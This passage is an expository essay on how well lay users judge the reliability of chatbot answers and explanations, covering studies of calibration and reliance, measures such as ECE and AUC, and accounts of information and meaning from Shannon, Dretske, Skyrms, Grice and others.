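# How well lay users judge the reliability of AI explanations and answers

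## The reader's task and what it means to do it well

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous amount of existing text. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets an answer and a few sentences supporting it. Often they asked because they didn't know the subject, so they can't check the answer. Psychologists and computer scientists study how well such readers tell reliable answers from unreliable ones, and whether the supporting text helps.

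In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, about a moving 1.5 kg cart that hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. The model had to choose which property the two carts share right after the collision: velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum. It chose velocity. One version of its reply began "I am sure" and gave the reason that "velocity is a vector quantity that is conserved in collisions". A reader who never studied physics must decide whether to believe this answer.

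The answer is right, since two carts that are stuck together move together, but the reason given for it is false. Collisions conserve momentum, so when the moving mass grows from 1.5 to 2 kg, the velocity drops by a quarter. A physicist would notice both that the answer is right and that the reason is wrong. A reader who doesn't know physics has only a confidently worded sentence with a technical term in it, and a similar sentence could also have accompanied a wrong answer.

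Many people are now in this position. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, in which 49% used chatbots and 24% did so daily. Searching for information was the most common use (42% of all adults), and 20% of adults asked chatbots for medical advice. Younger people use them more: 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, against 28% of older adults. Sixty percent of adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, a larger share than used chatbots. News and politics are less common uses. The University of Oxford's account of the latest Digital News Report, a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, says weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found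 that 8% of US adults were asking chatbots for election information in October. Of those, 71% wanted to know whether things they had heard elsewhere were accurate, which leaves open whether anyone checks the chatbots' answers.

### What the supporting text might reveal

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses *explanation* for any supporting details that come with an answer, whether or not they describe how the model arrived at it. This is close to everyday usage. When a model explains its own answer or behaviour, the text is a *self-explanation*, the term used in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024).

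An explanation could give a reader information about the process inside the model or about whether the answer is correct. People easily confuse the two because they tend to go together with a careful human expert. *Faithfulness* concerns only the process, and is how accurately an explanation reflects what led the model to its answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how fast the two carts move after the collision if the first was travelling at 4 metres per second. A model that works from the rule "collisions conserve velocity" will answer 4. If it then cites that rule, its explanation is perfectly faithful, even though the answer is wrong (it should be 3).

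*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful or true. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned that demand for user-friendly products pushes developers towards plausible explanations, possibly at the expense of faithful ones. Plausibility also depends on the reader. In Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein's *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), physics faculty gave ChatGPT's replies lower marks than first- and second-year students did. The students rated four replies to the question of why paper scraps in a glass of stirred water gather in the middle of the bottom, three written by ChatGPT and a correct one written by the researchers. One ChatGPT reply credited a "buoyancy effect", when the cause is a secondary current that friction with the glass sets up and that runs inward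 along the bottom. The students rated this reply's language about as highly as the correct reply's. They rated its scientific accuracy lower, but closer to the correct reply's than that of any other ChatGPT reply in the study.

The supporting text on a screen can come from several sources, including the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, that many current models write before giving a final answer. The trace can influence the answer because it comes first, but finding out whether it records how the model reached that answer requires experiments on the model. Users often don't see the trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary instead. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) exclude any hidden chain of thought from their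 definition of a justification because a reader can judge only from what the screen displays.

Other explanations, like the one about the carts, come after the answer. Steyvers and colleagues took whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability, then prompted the model again to explain that choice. For the version quoted above, the second prompt also told the model to say that it was sure and to use as few words as possible. With a different prompt, the same model gave the same answer and wrote that it was not sure. So "I am sure" carried no information about the model's confidence in its answer, velocity, though no reader could have known that from the text. An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it, but it might still describe the cause correctly, as a person's account of a decision sometimes does.

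Palod and colleagues asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. R1 shows its reasoning trace, but one group instead read each answer with an explanation by a different model, DeepSeek V3. V3 was given the problem and R1's answer and told to explain why the answer was correct, without seeing how R1 had worked. Half the answers were right, but even for those, V3's explanation could match R1's process only by coincidence. After each problem, the researchers asked whether the AI's reasoning had helped the participant understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes to 83% of V3's explanations and to 56.5% of R1's own traces. Raw traces are long and full of second thoughts, so a yes may have meant little more than "I could follow this". Asking readers whether an explanation shows the model's process has this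 problem because they can judge only by how plausible the explanation seems.

### Calibration and discrimination

A reader's judgement of correctness is easier to score than a judgement about process, because it can be checked against an answer key. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, had participants estimate the probability that the model's answer to each of 40 questions was correct.

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and gets six right. Ana rates every answer 90% likely to be right. She is overconfident by 30 points, the gap between her average confidence and the share of right answers. Ben rates every answer 60% likely to be right, so his *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers, is perfect. But he can't tell which four answers are wrong any better than Ana can. Both lack *discrimination*, the ability to give right answers higher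 confidence than wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. Within each bin, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, and ignore its sign. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

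Here *N* is the number of answers, *M* is the number of bins, and |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*. The terms conf and acc are the average confidence and the share of right answers in that bin. Ana's ECE is 0.30 and Ben's is 0. Since the formula drops the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, a reader with an ECE of 0.30 could be too trusting or too doubtful.

For discrimination, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC). Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUC is the probability that the reader gave the right one more confidence, with a tie counting as half:

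$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_r N_w}\sum_{i=1}^{N_r}\sum_{j=1}^{N_w}\Bigl[I(C_i>C_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(C_i=C_j)\Bigr]$$

*N*ᵣ and *N*_w are the numbers of right and wrong answers, *C*ᵢ and *C*ⱼ the confidence in a particular right and a particular wrong answer, and *I* equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means perfect discrimination and 0.5 means none. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For Ana and for Ben every pair is a tie, so each scores 12 out of 24, or 0.5. (The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print leaves out the term for ties. Taken literally it would give Ana and Ben 0, the score of someone who ranks every wrong answer above every right one.)

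A third reader, Chloe, says "80%" for five of the right answers and one wrong one, and "40%" for the other right answer and the other three wrong ones. Her ECE is 0.08, slightly worse than Ben's, and her AUC is 0.79. If she looks up only the four answers she rated 40%, she catches three of the four errors. Ben would have to look up all ten or pick at random. Dev says "99%" for every right answer and "95%" for every wrong one. His AUC is a perfect 1, but his ECE, with bins ten points wide, is 0.37, the worst of the four.

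The same split appears in models' own confidence scores. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes calibration as how well the scores reflect the average error rate, and discrimination as how well they identify which particular answers are wrong. In its example, a model has well-calibrated scores but gets 25% of its answers wrong. Reducing that to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also withhold more than half of the correct ones. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers separated right from wrong answers less well than the answering model's internal probabilities did.

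### Accepting and rejecting

Outside experiments, people rarely put a number on their confidence in an answer; they decide whether to use it. Accepting or acting on a wrong answer is *overreliance*, and accepting right answers while rejecting wrong ones is *appropriate reliance*.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well someone judges a model's answers. As Zhu and colleagues note, if a model is right on 90% of questions, a reader who accepts every answer makes the correct call 90% of the time, even without reading the justifications. That reader's score rises as the model improves. It is more informative to compare how often a reader accepts right answers with how often the same reader accepts wrong ones. The gap between these two rates measures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader who accepts 90% of both and a reader who accepts 20% of both show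 no discrimination, and differ only in their *acceptance threshold*, meaning how readily they accept answers in general.

Palod and colleagues report both rates from an experiment in which readers saw different kinds of text. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Average of the two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
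| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 6.2 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 15.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 21.0 points |
| Explanation by a second model | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 16.0 points |

The second model's explanations made readers more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, with a larger rise for the right ones. In Palod and colleagues' figures, readers of reasoning traces accepted more right answers than the answer-only group and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. This doesn't support the paper's view that traces push people towards acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. But the gain from 6 to 21 points could be due to chance, because each group had 25 people and each percentage rests on roughly a hundred judgements. It seems clear that all four groups took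 about half or more of the wrong answers to be right, even though each mistake cost them part of a bonus.

The best threshold for accepting an answer depends on how bad it is to believe a wrong answer compared with dismissing a right one. If the two mistakes are about equally bad, as with a trivia question, a reader should accept any answer that seems more likely right than wrong. With the dose of a medicine, believing a wrong answer might be nine times as bad, so the reader should accept an answer only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right. Applying this rule requires calibration, meaning that answers the reader is 95% sure of are right about 95% of the time. Dev ranks the ten answers flawlessly, but he is more than 90% sure of every one, so he would accept them all, including the four wrong ones. He could fix this by learning to raise his threshold to 97%. Changing the threshold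 wouldn't help Ben tell right answers from wrong ones, because he would still accept either all of them or none.

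## How much information a signal carries, and for whom

A reader who will accept an answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right has to estimate that likelihood. One starting point is how often the model is right on questions of that kind. The supporting text may then justify raising or lowering the estimate, by an amount that depends on how the text differs between right and wrong answers and on what the reader already knows. Most of the theory for this is much older than chatbots, and its usual examples are telephones, fuel gauges and animal alarm calls.

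### Shannon's mutual information

In 1948 Claude Shannon published a mathematical theory of communication, which deals with how well a receiver can reproduce what a source sends. It measures uncertainty in bits. Learning the result of a fair coin toss removes one bit, and learning the result of a die roll removes 2.6, the base-2 logarithm of six. When the possible states *s* of a source have different probabilities, their average uncertainty, or *entropy*, is

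$$H(S)=-\sum_{s}p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right. Whether any given answer is right then has an entropy of 0.88 bits. That is less than for a coin toss, because anyone who bets on "right" will usually win. *Mutual information* is the amount by which a signal *R* reduces this uncertainty on average:

$$I(S;R)=H(S)-H(S\mid R)$$

The last term is the receiver's average uncertainty after getting the signal. The phrase "I am sure" would remove all 0.88 bits of uncertainty if the model wrote it with every right answer and no wrong one, and would remove none if the model wrote it at the same rate with right and wrong answers.

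Another model, also right 70% of the time, might write "I am sure" with every wrong answer and no right one. The mutual information would again be 0.88 bits, although anyone who took the phrase at face value would be wrong every time. Mutual information measures how strongly the phrase is associated with correctness, but not whether it accompanies right answers or wrong ones.

The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983) made a broader complaint of this kind in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. If one message is that his grandmother had a stroke and another is that his daughter is getting married, an engineer can average how much information they carry but not what they are about. A chatbot user likewise has one particular text to judge, so an average over thousands of texts is little help.

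### Dretske's definition

Dretske wanted an account of what a single signal tells a receiver. In his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal *r* carries the information that *F* is the case if *F* is certain given the signal and the receiver's background knowledge *k*, but wasn't certain from *k* alone:

$$P(F\mid r,k)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(F\mid k)<1$$

His example for *k* is a shell game in which a peanut is under one of four shells. One player has already found shells 1 and 2 empty, and another has only just arrived. Both now see that shell 3 is empty. For the first player, this carries the information that the peanut is under shell 4, while the newcomer learns only that it is under one of the other three shells. In Shannon's units, seeing the empty shell removes one bit of uncertainty for the first player and 0.42 bits for the newcomer.

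The information a signal carries depends on the receiver's knowledge, but Dretske didn't think it was a matter of opinion. Once *k* is fixed, so is the information, and it is there on a printed page whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. He also distinguished information from meaning. When Herman says that he won't come to a party, that is all his sentence means, but it may also carry the information that he speaks English. Similarly, the sentence about velocity in the carts example is false, but a physicist can learn from it that its source makes mistakes about mechanics.

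In this sense, a signal carries information about something only if it depends on that thing. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature of its own room, so it carries information only about that room, even if the room next door happens to be equally warm. Similarly, the "I am sure" that Steyvers and colleagues got from GPT-3.5 depended on their prompt, not on the model's confidence.

The definition's weak point is that it requires certainty. Dretske required it partly because he saw no reason to say that someone has information they can't know from the signal. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones, nobody can know from this alone that the ball is red. He also wanted information to be preserved when it passes through a chain of signals. Suppose a probability of 91% were enough to carry information but 83% were not. If *C* makes *B* 91% likely and *B* makes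 *A* 91% likely, *C* might make *A* only 83% likely, so the information would be lost even though each link passed it on.

Suppes, in *Probability and information* (1983), replied that this is normal for information in the real world. People expect it to decay as it passes from one source to the next, and they allow for it. A Geiger counter misses some particles and gives some false alarms, but it would be absurd to conclude that an experiment with one conveys no information. A law office's knowledge of a lawyer's travel plans is likewise still worth something, even if it leaves open exactly where the lawyer is. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), calls this the "Stringency Problem" and considers it the most damaging one for Dretske's definition. The problem is serious for chatbots, because hardly any explanation makes it certain that an answer is right,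 so by this definition hardly any explanation carries the information that it is. Dretske's standard may suit a theory of knowledge, but a probability of 94% is still very useful to a reader who is deciding whether to look something up.

### Skyrms's account

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped the demand for certainty and defined a signal's content as the change it makes to the probabilities of the possible states of the world. Godfrey-Smith's *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* adds that these probabilities depend on the sender's dispositions, which include both the rule the sender follows and any errors in following it. A sender who is often wrong can therefore still send signals with content, as long as the signal makes some states more likely.

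Skyrms writes the content as a list with one entry for each state:

$$\left\langle \log_2\frac{P(s_1\mid r)}{P(s_1)},\;\log_2\frac{P(s_2\mid r)}{P(s_2)},\;\ldots\right\rangle$$

An entry is positive if the signal makes that state more likely, negative if it makes it less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. Scarantino gives an example with four states that are equally likely at first, which could be the four options in the question about the carts. After the signal, one option has a probability of 80%, two have 7% and one has 6%. The entry for the most likely option is 1.68, and the others are −1.84, −1.84 and −2.06. Weighting each entry by how often that state and that signal occur together, then adding up the results for all signals, gives Shannon's mutual information. The two accounts therefore give the same amounts, but Skyrms's also shows which states became more likely and which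 less likely.

Scarantino objects that a list of numbers doesn't name the states, so two signals about completely different matters could have the same list and therefore the same content. Labels easily fix this, as he grants in a footnote. His other objection is more serious for a reader with a threshold. The list gives only the changes, not the final probabilities, so it doesn't show what the world is probably like after the signal. This hardly matters when there are only two states, such as right and wrong. The probabilities must add up to one both before and after the signal, so simple algebra recovers them from any list that isn't all zeros. With four options, many sets of probabilities fit the same list. Scarantino proposes reporting both the change in each probability and its final value.

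### A model that is right 70% of the time

All of this is easier to see in one example. Take the model that gets 70% of its answers right, and suppose it uses confident wording in 95% of its right answers and in 90% of its wrong ones. In the rest it hedges. For 1,000 answers this gives:

| Wording | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 665 | 270 | 71.1% |
| Hedged | 35 | 30 | 53.8% |
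| All answers | 700 | 300 | 70.0% |

A reader can get to the last column without counting, by using Bayes's rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid r)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid r)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(r\mid \text{right})}{P(r\mid \text{wrong})}$$

The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is its probability if the answer is right divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. Multiplying the initial odds that the answer is right by this ratio gives the odds after the reader has seen the signal. The odds start at 70 to 30, or 2.33. Confident wording has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, so it raises the odds to 2.46, a probability of 71.1%. A hedge has a ratio of 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, so it halves the odds to 1.17, a probability of 53.8%.

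Confident wording gives the reader almost no information about whether an answer is right when 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones are confidently worded. In Skyrms's notation, with the entry for "right" first, confident wording has the content ⟨0.02, −0.06⟩ and a hedge has ⟨−0.38, 0.62⟩. The mutual information between wording and correctness is only 0.006 bits, out of 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is right. Part of the reason is that hedges, which are much more informative, appear in only 65 of every 1,000 answers.

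A hedged answer is still more likely to be right than wrong, so a user who rejected every hedged answer would lose 35 right ones to avoid 30 wrong ones. If the model were right 95% of the time and hedged on the same shares of its right and wrong answers, a hedged answer would still be 90% likely to be right. A hedge should therefore lower a user's confidence by an amount set by the likelihood ratio, but whether the user should reject the answer depends on how accurate the model is overall.

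The calculation also assumes that the reader knows how often the model sounds confident when it is wrong, which few users could know. Suppose a reader expects the model to behave like a careful colleague, who sounds confident in 95% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio would be 4.75, and the reader would end up 92% sure of an answer when 71% would be justified. The reader's only mistake would be assuming that the model sounds confident when wrong as rarely as the colleague does.

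### What the expert sees

Any reader can notice confident wording. Suppose that 40% of the wrong answers also have a slip in the explanation that only an expert can see, and that none of the right answers do. Leaving the wording aside, an expert will find no slip in all of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio for finding no slip is therefore 1/0.6, or 1.67, which raises the probability that an answer is right from 70% to 79.5%. In 1,000 answers, the expert finds no slip in 880, of which 700 are right. In the other 120, the expert sees a slip and knows that the answer is wrong.

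A novice who reads the same explanations can't tell which ones contain a slip, so the novice's estimate that an answer is right stays at 70% every time. Slips give the expert 0.24 bits of information per answer, about forty times as much as the wording does, and give the novice none. If slips and wording are independent among right answers and also among wrong ones, the expert can multiply the two likelihood ratios. A confidently worded explanation without a slip then raises the probability that the answer is right to 80.4%, less than one percentage point above what the expert's check gives alone.

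The assumption that right answers never come with slips is generous, since the answer about the carts was right but the reason given for it was false. If 10% of right answers had such a slip, an expert should think an answer 37% likely to be right after finding a slip and 78% likely after finding none. By Dretske's definition, the slip would then no longer carry the information that the answer is wrong, but by Skyrms's it would only have somewhat less content than before, which seems more sensible.

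In the shell game, both players see the empty shell, and one of them has further facts that make it decisive. Here, the novice doesn't notice that anything is wrong with the explanation. For the carts, telling the novice that collisions conserve momentum and not velocity would be enough, but whoever supplies that fact has to know that it is the one the novice is missing.

A physicist who has solved the problem also learns nothing from the explanation about whether the answer is right, because they already know. An explanation can help readers judge an answer only if they know enough to find fault with the explanation but not enough to have settled the question themselves. The number of such readers will vary widely by subject.

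### Measuring explanations as two channels

In real explanations, nobody knows the likelihood ratios in advance, and the possible signals are whole paragraphs. In *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2023) tried to estimate mutual information for such texts directly. They treat an explanation *E* as the end of two channels, one from the input *X*, the text the model judges, and one from the output *Y*, the model's verdict. They call *I*(*X*;*E*) the explanation's relevance and *I*(*Y*;*E*) its informativeness.

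Zhu and Rudzicz used a set of sentence pairs, where the task is to label whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For instance, "A person riding a bike on a snowy road" implies "A person rides a bike in winter". As explanations, they used both words that human annotators had picked out of the sentences and free text by ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT the two sentences and the correct label, and had it give a reason by completing a sentence that began "The label is".

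To make the calculations possible, they first turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to it. To estimate relevance, they trained a scoring function to match inputs with their explanations in batches of up to 64. The better the function matched them, the higher the estimated relevance. To estimate informativeness, they trained a simple predictor to guess the label from the explanation and compared its performance with that of a predictor given only random noise.

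The relevance estimates depended heavily on the embedding model. With OpenAI embeddings, relevance was 3.41 nats for the annotators' words and 2.88 nats for ChatGPT's text (a nat is 1.44 bits). With embeddings from RoBERTa, an older model, it was 0.06 and 0.00 nats for the same texts. Informativeness was close to zero with both models, between −0.002 and 0.03 nats. By comparison, a text that made the label certain would score about 1.1 nats if the three labels were equally common. Mutual information can't be negative, so the estimates contain some error.

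These figures measure what a particular piece of software could extract from a text, which could be much less than a person would. In one pair of sentences, the first describes a black and white bird standing on someone's hand, and the second describes two yellow birds waiting on the ground. ChatGPT's explanation for the label was "it doesn't match the description". Any human reader would conclude that the label is "contradiction", but with a third set of embeddings, from the company Cohere, the explanation scored only 0.003 nats for informativeness. Zhu and Rudzicz were surprised that the relevance scores were so small, since embeddings can hold hundreds of nats. But a method that matches explanations in batches of 64 can't return more than 4.16 nats, the natural logarithm of 64, and the highest-scoring examples in the paper are at exactly that value.

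A high relevance score is also easy to get. One top-scoring text says that the person is riding a bike and that the weather is snowy, which mostly repeats the input. For ChatGPT's text, shared wording and similar measures accounted for 57% to 60% of the variation in relevance with two of the three embeddings. Zhu and Rudzicz also report a slight trade-off between relevance and informativeness in ChatGPT's explanations. The correlations are between −0.05 and −0.14, so relevance would explain at most 2% of the variation in informativeness.

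Even with perfect estimates, neither channel would show chatbot users whether an answer is right, which is what they want to know. They can already see the answer, so they don't have to infer it from the explanation. Correctness is a third variable, and it never varied in this experiment because ChatGPT explained only correct labels. Given a wrong label, it could have written an equally informative text in favour of it. No people read the explanations, so the study doesn't show for whom they are informative. Zhu and Rudzicz do mention a measure that takes the reader into account. Jung and Nardelli (2020) used conditional mutual information, which counts only what an explanation adds to what a user already knows. Dretske's *k* also makes information relative to the receiver's knowledge, but his definition requires certainty where conditional mutual information takes an average.

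### What a simpler explanation must miss

Most explanations are far simpler than the model that produced the answer, so it seems plausible that they must leave something out. Rao (2025) proves a version of this in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao measures a model's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output for every input. There is no general method for calculating it, but it is useful in proofs. Rao defines an explanation as another program that stands in for the model and is simple enough for people to understand.

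The theorem is that any explanation simpler than the model by more than a fixed margin must give a different output from the model for at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's short program would also compute the model, so the model would be no more complex than the explanation. That contradicts the assumption that the explanation is simpler.

"At least one input" is a very weak guarantee. Imagine a model that answers a million yes-or-no questions by a simple rule, apart from a thousand patternless exceptions. Listing the exceptions takes about 11,400 bits. An explanation that gives only the rule saves nearly all of those bits and still matches the model on 99.9% of the questions. Rao also argues that no regulation can pursue unrestricted capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error at once. That argument depends heavily on what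 counts as negligible, since one mismatch in a thousand would not matter in a trivia game but might in a hospital.

Rao also tries to work out how large an accurate explanation has to be. If a model's output changes only gradually with its input, an explanation can divide the input space into boxes and give one output for each box. When ten divisions per dimension are fine enough, two dimensions need a hundred boxes and ten dimensions need ten billion. This shows that an explanation of that size is sufficient, but a much shorter one may exist. Rao also states a lower limit for every function that changes gradually, which can't be right as stated, because a function that always gives the same output meets that condition and a one-line program reproduces it perfectly.

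The text under a chatbot's answer concerns only that answer, not the whole model. Rao also proves that explaining a model in the neighbourhood of one input is never harder than explaining it everywhere. "The model applied the rule that collisions conserve velocity" could be a short and completely accurate account of one answer about the carts. The theorem matters when a reader extends that account to other questions. The model might use this rule only for carts that stick together and do something else when they bounce apart. A reader who expected the same rule there would predict the model's answer incorrectly, and a text that covered every such case might be too long for anyone to read.

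The theorem also compares an explanation only with the model, not with the truth. The rule that collisions conserve momentum is far simpler than any language model, so if it is used to explain one, the two must differ somewhere, and where they differ the rule may well be right and the model wrong. The rule is more helpful to someone learning mechanics than an exact description of the model would be, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model's next answer, because it leaves out the model's mistakes.

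## What readers infer from a speaker's choice of what to say

Listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker chooses to say and what the speaker leaves out. A fuel gauge reading can carry as much information as a sentence, but it doesn't involve this choice. To interpret the choice, listeners need some idea of what the speaker knows and wants, and it isn't obvious what they should assume about a language model.

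### Grice on meaning and conversation

In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice separated two senses of the word "mean". Spots on a child's skin mean measles only if the child has measles. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has miscounted and there are empty seats. Grice called the link between spots and measles *natural meaning*, which is close to what Dretske later called information. The rings have *speaker's meaning*, because the conductor uses them to tell people something. In Grice's analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect an audience, and intends this to happen because the audience recognises her intention.

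In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) explain that Grice wanted the last part of this definition to separate telling from showing. Someone who sees a seashell in a speaker's pocket believes it is there because they saw it, while someone who is only told about it has to rely on the speaker's word. Grice noticed that arguments don't fit the definition well, because a person who gives an argument wants the audience to be convinced by the premises rather than by trust in the speaker.

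An AI explanation is written as an argument, but for a novice who has to take its premises on trust, it is just another assertion from the same source as the answer.

Grice also described how listeners infer more than a speaker states. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he proposed that people expect each other to follow certain maxims: give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader reasonably concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, because the teacher knows the student's work, knows what the reader wants to hear about, and would have praised the work if possible.

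### A formal model of explanation

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, turn this kind of reasoning into a model of what happens when someone asks why something happened. The listener knows that it happened, but has several possible causal stories *w* in mind and gives each a probability. A "literal" listener who hears "because of *X*" drops every story in which *X* wasn't a cause and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. The speaker knows the true story. For each message *m* she could send, she works out how well the literal listener's next decision would turn out, *U*(*m*, *w*), and subtracts the cost of producing and understanding the message:

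$$P_S(m\mid w)\propto \exp\bigl(\beta\,[\,U(m,w)-\mathrm{cost}(m)\,]\bigr)$$

The higher *β* is, the more reliably she picks the best message. A "pragmatic" listener then uses Bayes's rule, asking how likely the speaker would be to choose this message under each story:

$$P_L(w\mid m)\propto P(w)\,P_S(m\mid w)$$

In one of the paper's examples, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob also forgot Charlie's birthday last week. He thinks it equally likely that Charlie is cross only about the lateness or about both things. He will apologise for being late, but should he mention the birthday? The right choice is worth 1 to him and the wrong one −1. Charlie leaves the room, and Alice has time to give Bob one reason. If Bob took her literally, he could expect these results:

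| What Alice says | Only the lateness matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|
| "Because you were late" | 0 | 0 |
| "Because you forgot the birthday" | −1 | 1 |

The first row is zero because Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, so he would still be guessing. The table also shows that Alice does better to mention the birthday if both things matter, and the lateness if only that matters. So when she says "because you were late", Bob can conclude from her choice that the birthday isn't a problem.

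How much Bob learns depends on how closely Alice follows her preferences and on what she knows. If she follows them only loosely, with *β* = 1 and equal costs, she will say "late" 73% of the time when only the lateness matters and 27% of the time when the birthday matters too. Bob should then be 73% sure that only the lateness matters if he hears "late". If nobody told her about the birthday, she would say "late" in either case, so Bob should stay at 50%.

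Listeners can even infer how causes combine. Suppose a thatched house burns down during a drought, in a place where droughts are common and thatched roofs are rare. If a fire needs both, changing the roof would usually have prevented it, while ending the drought would have made a difference only to the few thatched houses. A helpful speaker will therefore mention the roof. If either cause is enough, the speaker will mention the drought by the same reasoning. A listener who hears "because the roof was thatched" can then guess that the fire needed both, and experiments cited by Harding and colleagues found that people make such inferences.

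The paper's examples assume that the speaker knows the whole causal story and wants only to help, and it leaves other kinds of speaker to future work. It also assumes that the listener already has all the relevant variables in mind, though it acknowledges that explanations are often most useful when they introduce new ones. A novice will normally be missing some of these variables, and may never have heard of momentum, for example.

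Someone who reads a chatbot's explanation that has no caveats may reason, as Bob does, that any serious doubt would have been mentioned. That inference is sound only if the model would have detected the doubt and then written about it. Otherwise, the reader is in the same position as Bob when Alice has never heard about the birthday, except that the reader doesn't know this.

### Epistemic vigilance

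People can understand a statement without believing it. Sperber and colleagues argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call *epistemic vigilance*, for avoiding misinformation from others. Some of these mechanisms are for judging the source, who has to be both competent and benevolent. Both qualities can vary with the subject and the occasion. For example, Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Judging a source case by case takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions instead. In one experiment the paper describes, participants rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This shows that the impressions form quickly, but not that they are accurate. Even people with special training are poor at detecting lies from a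 speaker's behaviour.

Listeners also check the content of what they are told against their own beliefs. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Understanding her brings to mind that doctors study for many years, so you notice the conflict. You then have to give up either your belief about Gil or some of your trust in Lucy. This check takes little effort because it uses only beliefs the listener already has, so it does little for someone new to a subject. For example, the false statement that collisions conserve velocity conflicts with nothing a physics novice believes.

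Some psychologists think that people accept what they hear by default and examine it only afterwards. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that it matters to no one whether such a statement is false. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood does matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own symptoms has good reason to be vigilant, so default acceptance is probably not the main problem. But they may still lack the knowledge to check the answer.

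A speaker who expects doubt can offer an argument. The listener can then accept the conclusion without trusting the speaker about it, as long as they accept the premises and see that the conclusion follows. On this account, reasoning exists largely so that speakers can convince vigilant listeners and listeners can judge the arguments they hear. Speakers look for arguments that support what they already think.

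### Speakers who want to persuade

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that knowing a speaker is partisan only partly protects a listener from manipulation. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both mistakes equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the results fully and honestly, and the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

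Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the 30% who are guilty. Of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge is assumed to convict in a tie. So the judge convicts 60 people, knowing that half of them are innocent.

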